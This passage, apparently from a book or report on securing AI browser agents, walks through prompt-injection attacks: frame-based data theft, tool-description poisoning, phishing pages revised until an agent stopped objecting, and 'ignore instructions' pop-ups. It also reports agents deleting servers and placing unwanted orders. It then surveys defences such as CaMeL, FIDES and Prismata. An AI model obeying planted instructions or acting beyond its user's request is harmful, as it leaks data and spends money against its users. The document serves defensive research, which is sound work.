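Browser agents can gain all three of Meta's abilities as soon as their users log in to a website. An ordinary browser's same-origin policy stops a page from reading or changing pages from other origins. An origin is a combination of protocol, domain name and port, so in practice it usually means one website. If the user has a bank and a dishonest shop open in two tabs, the shop's scripts can't read the bank's page.

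The same-origin policy restricts websites, not the person using the browser. A person can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a shop's page in another. A browser agent acts in the user's place, so it can do this too, and the browser has no way to distinguish copying that the user wanted from copying that text on the shop's page prompted.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe an attack that exploits this using a frame, an area of a web page that displays content from another site.

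1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame displaying a sensitive site.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads the page and the frame together, including a planted instruction to put the summary into a form.
4. The agent types the summary, with the sensitive content, into the form.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the content.

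Many sensitive sites block other sites from displaying them in frames, and browsers often don't send the cookies that would log the user in to a framed site. The attack is more worrying in reverse, when a malicious advertisement in a frame steals from the page around it. Frame restrictions don't help then, because the user opened the sensitive page directly.

In January and February 2026, the two researchers, from the University of Washington, tested seven browser products on websites they had built for the purpose. Both versions of the attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet had the access the attack requires, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them, though they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. The table shows some of their results, with the two modes of Atlas listed separately.

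| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Types text when a page asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
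| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

The last column comes from a simple test in which the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. An agent that refused might still follow a more carefully written injection. A "No" can mean either that the agent lacks an ability or that its model declined to use it, and the researchers couldn't always tell which.

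In Firefox, the software enforces the limit. The agent receives text from the page only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, and that text leaves out the frames. No injection can make the agent reveal text it never received. But the agent also can't fill in a form or place an order, so it couldn't buy the water filter.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. That response misses their warning about how browsers keep sites separate. In an ordinary browser, program code enforces the separation, however persuasive a page is. In the browsers with broad access, the separation is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August 2026 and move its main features to the ChatGPT app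 and a browser extension. Although Atlas has been withdrawn, other products still use the design.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also attributes attacks to inadequate isolation. These attacks range from spreading false information to leaking data between sites, and the paper compares them to flaws that web developers spent years learning to prevent. *MUZZLE*, an automated system for finding injections, found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three attacks that crossed from one application to another.

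Developers can restore some of the lost separation between sites with controls outside the model. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) adds an enforcement mechanism called SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard reduced violations to zero on the paper's own benchmark, with no significant loss of usefulness, and made the browser 2% to 6% slower. The benchmark may not include every way to move data between sites, but these results suggest that developers could block many of them without making the agent impractical.

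### False information that crosses between sites

Besides stealing data, a malicious page can make the agent act on another site where the user is logged in. In Zenity's demonstrations, Atlas ordered something cheap from Amazon and then got Amazon's own shopping agent to exchange it for an Xbox, and Gemini in Chrome deleted a user's rented servers. Neither attack required sending private information to the attacker.

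Some failures require no planted instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine information from different websites through saved chats. They suggest that a user might visit a phishing site that gives a false phone number for their bank. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent, but later lose track of where the number came from and give it to the user when they want to call the bank. SOPGuard's kind of separation could help if it covered saved chats. A rule against sending data between sites would not help, because the agent is only answering its user's question.

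Zenity also poisoned the browsing histories of all five products it tested. A malicious site quickly cycled through web addresses so that the history seemed to show visits to pornography or searches about embarrassing illnesses. A browser agent that summarises the history could then report that the user had made these visits and searches.

These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation, although approval prompts failed to stop some of the attacks. According to SC Media, Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it, while the other companies disputed some or considered them not worth fixing.

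### When a tool's description becomes a reading channel

An agent also reads text about its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and supplies each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The agent's software typically places this information in the model's context so that the model can determine when and how to use each tool.

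The server's developer can therefore show the model text before the agent opens any web page. An instruction hidden in a tool's description can work even if the agent never uses that tool. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack, which it called tool poisoning, with a tool that appeared only to add numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along with the numbers. The company also pointed out that a server could change a tool's description after the user had approved the tool.

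Suppose the filter agent's user installs a free MCP tool that converts inches to millimetres. Although the tool looks safe, its description could contain a false statement about which shops are reliable, and the agent would have that statement in its context when it used the payment tool.

Tools that take actions usually also bring text into the agent's context. A payment service, for example, returns a confirmation that may include a message from the shop. If all *n* of an agent's tools both act and return text, there are *n*² routes from incoming text to an action. This count overstates the danger from tool descriptions, because they seldom need to change. A developer can review a description, store an approved copy and block the tool if the text later differs, but can't do this with search results.

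A single server can also combine all the parts of Willison's trifecta. The official MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, and had access to private projects. It could also create pull requests, or proposed changes to code, which could make private material public. A planted report could therefore start a leak without any other tool. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three abilities they have, so that the software can block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. This would help honest developers, but a malicious server could make a false declaration.

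### Does every capability corrupt?

A new tool almost always adds routes for bad content to reach the agent, because the tool's description and replies enter the context. It may also add new kinds of loss. Raghavan and Schneier's phrase "Every capability corrupts" describes this exposure well, but it is too strong as a claim about total harm, because a tool can also lower the chance that the agent acts on bad content from its other channels.

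An added tool can reduce the number of wrong orders even though it gives false information another route to the agent. Suppose that in 1,000 errands, an agent ordering refrigerator parts meets a false claim of compatibility 20 times and believes it in half of these cases, which leads to ten wrong orders. The agent is then given a tool that looks up part numbers in the manufacturer's current catalogue. If it always checks the catalogue and this catches eight of the ten errors, two remain. Suppose also that mistakes in the catalogue cause one wrong order that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made. The total is then three wrong orders instead of ten.

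The numbers are invented, but in general a checking tool reduces harm if it prevents more loss than it introduces. It also has to be used. Bi and colleagues' agents rarely checked a fake brand independently, so a catalogue that the agent can choose to consult might prevent very few errors. A developer could instead have the code run the check before every purchase.

Tools that let an agent act can also be worth adding, since an agent can't complete a purchase without a way to pay. But a tool that takes actions and doesn't gather information rarely makes the agent's other information more accurate, so its benefit has to come from the work it does.

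### Whether better judgement makes up for greater reach

Newer models resist planted instructions better. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 3.2 times as often as GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. If all routes were equally likely to fail and equally harmful when they did, an agent on Astra could have about 3.2 times as many routes for the same expected harm. Going from five tools that both read and act to nine would use up that whole improvement, because it increases the routes from 25 to 81.

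Dziemian and colleagues' contest showed that general ability is a poor guide to this kind of resistance. In SearchGEO, models also differed widely in how often they accepted false evidence. Progress against false evidence is less clear than against instructions, since recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 still often recommended the fake brands they encountered.

Greater ability can even help an attack. Zenity had trouble getting Gemini in Chrome to open a malicious web address until the researchers split the address into pieces and had the model reassemble it, which a less capable model might have failed to do. An agent that explains its suspicions can also help an attacker. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Guardio intercepted Comet's running commentary on a phishing page and used it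 to revise the page automatically. In under four minutes, Comet no longer objected to the page. Guardio warned that such a page would work on everyone who used the same agent.

Claude for Chrome had the greatest reach of the products tested in the University of Washington study. It could read passwords hidden behind dots and run its own code inside other sites' pages. In the simple test, it refused the page's instruction, while Atlas in Agent Mode, which couldn't run such code, obeyed. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner still caution users particularly against Claude for Chrome, because a successful injection could do more through it.

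Some attacks on an agent with broad access don't involve the model's judgement. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in how Claude for Chrome starts nine built-in tasks. The software waited for a click but didn't check that it came from the user, so any other browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. Even a more careful model would have had no reason to doubt the request.

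*Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that safe browser agents need better architecture instead of better models, since even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems. This is a sound argument for limiting what an agent can access and do, because a limit enforced by code still holds when the model is fooled. The agent still needs judgement, however. A spending limit can keep the filter agent from losing more than the price of one filter, but the agent still has to decide which of five pages has the right part number, and it may have permission to use all five.

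## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use program code to limit everything an agent does, not just its spending. Their designers assume that a model may follow any instruction it reads. They therefore build the software so that text from an untrusted web page can't determine which actions the agent takes, a principle much older than language models.

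### Biba's two rules

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed that a computer system give every program and piece of data an integrity level and enforce two rules.

- No read down: a program may not read data with a lower integrity level than its own.
- No write up: a program may not change data with a higher integrity level than its own.

In the filter errand, the decision to pay has high integrity and a stranger's web page has low integrity. "No read down" means an agent with a payment tool may not open the shop's page. "No write up" means software that has read the page may not change the order, or the notes that later orders rely on. The rules, applied literally, make the errand impossible, since the agent has to learn the part number from somewhere.

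Biba also described a looser policy, under which a program may read low-integrity data but drops to that level when it does. Some recent agents work this way, using trust labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any one of them is:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

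It is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the output gets the combined label of the whole context. The agent's code then refuses any consequential tool call, such as a payment, that the model generates when its context is labeled untrusted. Tracking labels and enforcing rules on them is called information-flow control.

An agent with only these checks can no longer make payments once it reads its first search result. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured how the checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, travel booking and the chat service Slack. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. On Slack, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

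### One model plans, another reads

In 2023 Simon Willison suggested splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given fetched content. A quarantined model reads the fetched content but has no tools. The agent's code passes information between them in named variables. For example, if the quarantined model extracts a part number from a page, the code stores it under a name such as `part`, and the privileged model can request an order for `part` without receiving its value.

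Even if a command on the shop's page takes complete control of the quarantined model, that model can only produce text, which goes into a variable that the planner doesn't read. The agent can therefore read the page and still make a payment, although no single model does both.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before the first page

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a working system based on the two-model pattern, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs.

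1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the result of each tool call in a variable and tracks which data each value depends on.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of text, such as a summary, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as another untrusted variable.
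4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a security policy. The policy might, for example, forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

For the filter errand, a simplified program might look like this:

```
results = search("water filter for refrigerator RX-200")
pages   = read_pages(results, limit=5)
choice  = quarantined_model(
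            "Which filter fits an RX-200, and which shop sells it cheapest?",
            pages, returns=[part, shop, price])
if choice.price <= 60:
    order(part=choice.part, shop=choice.shop, quantity=1)
```

The whole program exists before the agent opens a page, just as the command in a parameterised database query exists before the customer's text arrives.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the shop's page contains an instruction to order ten filters, the order doesn't change, because the program already sets the quantity to 1. An instruction to email the user's home address to someone also has no effect, because the program sends no email. Repeated attempts helped attackers against models trained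 to resist injection, but they don't help here, because no wording can add a line to the program.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexibility makes it hard to determine in advance where a plan's information will flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

### Actions and the values inside them

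Control-flow integrity leaves the page in control of part of the outcome. Write *u* for the user's request and *d* for everything the tools return. The plan depends on *u* and on the tool descriptions, but not on *d*. Running it produces a series of calls

*f*₁(*a*₁), *f*₂(*a*₂), …, *f*ₙ(*a*ₙ),

where each *f* is a tool and each *a* is the set of values passed to it. The plan determines every series of calls that can occur. The values can still depend on *d*, and so can the choice between branches that the plan already contains. A web page therefore can't add an action, but it can supply the contents of a permitted one and affect whether it happens.

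Suppose the shop falsely states that its filter fits an RX-200. The quarantined model may then return the shop's part number, and the program, running exactly as written, orders the wrong filter. The next table shows what several kinds of planted text do to the program above.

| What the shop's page contains | Result |
|---|---|
| A command to order ten filters | One filter, because the plan sets the quantity |
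| A command to email the user's address | No email, because the plan has no such call |
| A false claim that the filter fits | The agent may order the wrong filter |
| A price lower than the shop will charge | The price check passes, and only a limit in the payment tool can stop the overcharge |
| A command to report this shop as the cheapest | The order may go to this shop |

The last row shows that a planted instruction can still succeed if it changes only a value, so separating actions from values is different from separating instructions from false evidence. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email telling the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person as planned.

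Security policies can restrict values to some extent. For instance, the interpreter could accept only shops the user has approved, which would exclude most swindlers but also the honest small shop. It could require a trusted part number, but every part number in this errand comes from the web, so that rule would block all purchases. Neither rule can establish whether the filter fits, which requires checking whether the claim is true.

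### FIDES carries labels from step to step

A CaMeL program can branch, but the privileged model can't revise it after the agent starts reading. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns a result, the code compares each part's label with the label on the planner's context. It shows the planner the parts that are at least as trusted as the context and replaces the rest with variables. The context stays trusted, so the planner can still request a payment.

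Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents to choose the next step. It can read the variable, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, and the code then blocks further consequential calls. Alternatively, it can have the quarantined model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no, and read only that answer. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy could allow the planner to act on it.

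Restricting the format of answers keeps commands away from the planner but doesn't make the answers accurate. A dishonest shop can falsely answer "yes" to "Does this filter fit?", and that answer takes only one bit. Choosing one shop out of five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

FIDES also offers a formal guarantee of secrecy that covers direct flows of private data but not indirect ones. If an agent opens one website when the answer in a private email is yes and another when it is no, the owners of those sites can infer the answer. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

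The labels can also help with saved notes. In FIDES, whatever a tool writes takes the combined label of everything that went into the call. If the memory store keeps these labels, a note based on the small shop's page is still labeled untrusted when the agent retrieves it six months later, even if the note no longer mentions its source.

In the AgentDojo tests, attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and never against FIDES with them. The last result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues set up and scored the test. They labelled every data field targeted by any attack in the benchmark as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The benchmark itself recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, which they reclassified after reading the runs. Across all the designs,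 the cases they reclassified included attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's course of action, though an altered value alone could harm someone buying a filter.

The added security reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed. The table shows the percentage completed when no attack was present. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

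| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four environments, task completion drops from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Travel was the only environment where FIDES did not outperform the ordinary agent with checks, because the policies there allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. FIDES did much better with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which raised its travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now several generations old, so the losses could be considerably smaller with a current model.

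Hiding text from the planner can also affect its judgement. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the payments' amounts and dates but not their untrusted descriptions. It classed a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description, which the benchmark counted as a success.

### When the action is only a click

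CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools that have clear meanings. A call to `send_email` with a recipient and a message shows what will happen, and a policy can refer to it. A browser agent mostly clicks numbered elements, and clicking element 101 might buy a product, post a comment or reset a password, depending on the page.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed plan but makes it large enough to cover what the screen might show. The privileged model writes branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing, and a quarantined vision model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half the steps are precautions that don't run.

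The system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop programs. That figure corresponds to 62 of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. It is generous because it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. The first-attempt rate is more relevant for an errand that ends in a payment, because the user can't place five orders and keep only the best one.

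The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own system. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. When the plan called for dealing with cookie notices, the vision model located the fake one, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering because the attacker uses an action that the plan already permits. Comparing the screen with the page's HTML caught the trick in simple banners but not in more elaborate ones. A second model could tell fake notices from real ones, but only by interfering with ordinary tasks. Carefully altered pixels in an advertisement got past both kinds of check.

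### Prismata labels the parts of a page

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in which the agent chooses its actions as it goes. A layer between the agent and the browser removes or disables parts of each page before the agent sees them.

1. A policy model, which receives only the user's task, decides whose content the task requires. The options are the site's developer, its users, marketplace sellers, and outsiders such as advertisers.
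2. For every button, link and form field, another model decides whether using it falls within the task. It sees the element and the chain of HTML elements that enclose it, but nothing else on the page, so a planted instruction elsewhere can't influence the decision.
3. A labelling step determines who wrote each part of the page. It works inwards from the outermost element and fixes each label before looking at what that element contains. A section marked "Customer reviews" therefore gets the label for user content before the model has read a single review.
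4. Program code removes the content that the task doesn't need, makes the remaining outside content read-only, and rejects any click that the labels don't allow.

Prismata applies Biba's rules to the labelling as well as to the agent. The model that labels a section doesn't read the less trusted text inside it, and nothing inside a section can be more trusted than the section itself.

This works only if a heading or other structural clue comes before the untrusted text on a page. Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of the pieces contained something an agent could click or fill in, and nearly all of those came after such a clue. The exceptions made up about 0.1% of the total.

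Prismata was tested with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini in WebArena, which hosts working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other websites. The attacks were pop-up advertisements that offered a shortcut, falsely announced that the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for instance by clicking on it.

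| Measure (averages over three runs) | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, "shortcut" pop-ups | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Attack success, "task complete" pop-ups | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, "ignore instructions" pop-ups | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, all three | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |

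Prismata stopped the agent from completing about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Even without the defence, the agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks, so the test gives little indication of how many a more capable agent would lose. Over 20 tasks with caching, Prismata raised the price of the model calls from $1.11 to $1.62 and made their total duration about 2.5 times as long.

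Villa and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to Prismata on 20 tasks, and none succeeded. A sample that small could miss a failure rate of a few percent. The result on WASP, an existing benchmark for attacks on web agents, was hardly informative because only one of the attacks worked even on the unprotected agent.

Pop-up advertisements are probably among the easier things for Prismata to handle, because tasks rarely need them and the software can remove them. When a shopping task needs reviews, as it often does, Prismata lets the agent read them but not click on anything inside them. This stops a review from making the agent reply with the user's card number, but the review can still contain false claims about the product. Villa and colleagues explicitly leave fake reviews out of scope, because an agent misled by one into buying a different product still uses only the permissions its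 task requires.

They also assume that the site is honest. Prismata trusts content from a site's developer, which includes any text a shop plants on its own product page. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their scan of the web. Prismata is therefore better suited to large, reputable marketplaces with a lot of third-party text than to small, unknown shops.

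### A protected agent can mislead another

Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents in which a coordinator could call one agent to read a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

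The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text correctly, as an untrusted variable that their planners never received. But the coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore processed the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the email as well as the Slack message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next.

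Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents separately and keeps the labels attached to the values. On a benchmark they adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% suggests that attacks rarely exploit this gap unless designed to, but the constructed attack shows that a determined attacker can.

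Agents also completed fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the best ones. These experiments applied no security policies to the values, so they tested only the guarantee about actions.

### Tasks that resist a plan fixed in advance

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same series of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is an example, since the agent doesn't need to know what the emails say. The filter errand is nearly data-independent, as long as the first search finds a suitable part.

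In open-ended research, however, each search depends on what the last one found. If a forum thread mentions that the refrigerator's maker has replaced the old filter, the agent needs to look up the new one. A planner could write a loop in which the quarantined model proposes the next query. Control-flow integrity would still keep the web pages from triggering a payment, but their content would determine what the agent searches for next.

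A research agent that can only search and write a report gains little from these designs. Its greatest danger is a false conclusion, which is a value rather than an action. Zhu and colleagues planted documents that misled research agents more than half the time without requiring them to do anything outside their normal work.

A fixed plan is even harder to use when the task is to follow a stranger's instructions. In several AgentDojo banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design. The coding agent in *The Long Con on the Web* also had to learn which steps to take from help pages. If the right steps exist only in untrusted text, the software must either refuse to take them or get permission, usually from the user but sometimes from someone else the user trusts.

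### Approvals, policies and current products

Developers of commercial agents have mostly relied on asking the user for permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code can read information on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Computer Use also ask for confirmation before consequential actions. Some products go further and restrict the agent in code, as Firefox does with its page summaries. CaMeL and FIDES both have public code, but the published evidence for them comes from benchmarks, not everyday use.

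Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to designs such as FIDES because commercial agents stop for approval. Researchers score the protected agent on what it completes without human help, then compare it with an unprotected agent that could not safely run unsupervised. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting the approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes, and measuring the share of tasks it can complete with at most *k* approvals each.

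The Prudentia planner builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without approvals, and reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The email then becomes fully trusted, so a user who overlooks an eleventh job that someone has added to the list approves that one too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals under benign conditions and assumed that a person would grant them, so their results measure how many interruptions were avoided but not how well people decide what to approve.

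Someone must also write the policies that the code enforces. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that CaMeL and FIDES take these policies as given. Their system, also from Microsoft, derives a profile of an agent's proper work from the organisation's rules, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. With this profile, a classifier's average score for sorting requests into four classes (legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious) rose from 45% to 79%.

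A company could prepare such a profile for an agent that thousands of employees use. But someone buying a water filter is unlikely to write any rules, so the developer has to choose defaults that suit most purchases. The profile also can't replace control-flow integrity. When Copty and colleagues used it to remove planted instructions from incoming text, protection succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier filter. An attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding within a few attempts.

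## Checking where web content comes from and whether it is true

An agent that settles its plan before opening a web page can still order the wrong filter, because it gets the part number from the web. Reducing that risk requires checking who published the content and whether it is true. Cryptography can do much to establish the publisher, but checking the truth of the content usually requires comparing sources or asking a person who knows the subject.

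### What a digital signature covers

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file *m*, the signer's software computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. It then combines the hash with the private key:

σ = Sign(private key, hash(*m*)).

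A reader's software recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature σ matches. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. An organisation that vouches for the signer issues a certificate linking the public key to a name. Unlike HTTPS protection, a signature stays with the file, so it can reveal a change that an intruder made on the publisher's server.

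The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found, publishes an open standard for signing media. Provenance is the checkable record of who produced content and what has happened to it since. The standard stores this record in a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The manifest is cryptographically bound to the file, so nobody can move it to a different file unnoticed.

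According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: that validation software can detect tampering with the manifest, and that it can detect changes to the file, except in an "exclusion range" that the signature doesn't protect. The paper argues that software should detect a change to any part of the file, including non-C2PA metadata.

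A reader can verify that the manifest is unaltered, that the protected part of the file matches it, and whose certificate signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an attacker can strip a manifest and attach a new one with different statements. The name on the certificate matters because the new signature may be valid but comes from a different signer.

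### A valid signature on a wrong part number

Suppose the refrigerator maker publishes its parts list as a signed PDF. The list wrongly gives filter A for the user's model because an employee copied the part number from the wrong row. The agent's code finds that the hash matches and the certificate belongs to the maker, so it confirms that nobody has altered the list since the maker signed it. The agent then orders a filter that doesn't fit. A dishonest shop could pass the same checks with a false test report signed in its own name.

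The signature works as designed in both cases, because it proves only who made the claim. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The signature on a bulletin is still valid if the presenter misstates a figure, but it lets viewers tell a real bulletin from a forged one. The maker's signature would likewise help readers detect a fake parts list published under the maker's name.

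People may read more into a credential than it proves. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues report that provenance labels increase trust in digital news platforms (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*). More trust is appropriate if the label helps readers recognise a reliable publisher, but not if they think it means someone has checked the facts.

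### When the record is missing

Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing manifest. Credentials are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), by a supporter of the standard, reports that finding a photo online with its credentials intact was very difficult, because social media and publishing software routinely strip metadata.

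Every month, IPTC checks the lead photographs of recent news articles for C2PA manifests. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found one in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 images, in the run of 1 November 2026. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images had one in the July run. Thirteen of these manifests were valid, one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the images, Adobe three, Canva two and IPTC itself four, so no camera maker or news publisher had signed any of the 15.

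These figures cover only news photographs. They may also make the news industry look better than it is, since IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that lead photographs are the most likely to arrive from an agency with their credits intact. IPTC also can't easily tell whether a publisher stripped credentials or never had them.

The supply of signed media is growing. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* cites Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera that now support content credentials, though the Initiative exists to promote them. But the software that receives media also has to read the information attached to it. Meta's image generator marks its output as AI-made with a different, unsigned metadata tag. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok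 and YouTube did not.

The standard's narrow coverage of text is a bigger problem for the filter errand. Young and colleagues note that C2PA can protect text only in formats that hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. The product pages, reviews and forum threads that the agent reads are ordinary web text.

An agent that rejected all unsigned content would reject nearly everything on the web. If it gave signed and unsigned content equal weight, a forger could get around the check by leaving out the signature. Signatures help most when the agent has reason to expect them. For example, if a refrigerator maker signs every parts list it publishes and the agent's code has a record of this, an unsigned list in the maker's name is suspicious.

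### Approved sites and curated indexes

A developer can also restrict where pages come from. The simplest way is for the agent's code to discard search results from domains that aren't on an approved list. A curated index is stricter because the agent searches only a private collection of individual pages that reviewers have accepted and copied.

Such restrictions can stop many attacks. In SearchGEO, a test of search agents by Chen and colleagues, the hypothetical attacker could not publish on government or university sites or on Wikipedia. An agent that read only those sites would never have encountered the planted pages, but it would also have found little help with tasks such as choosing a password manager.

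In the filter errand, a cautious list might keep the refrigerator maker's support page and the large marketplace but exclude the comparison article, the forum thread and the small shop. The user would miss the lowest price. If the maker's page were out of date and the forum answer correct, the list would also exclude the only right answer. The coding agent in *The Long Con on the Web* got its help from new, unknown sites, so a list of familiar domains would have hindered it even more.

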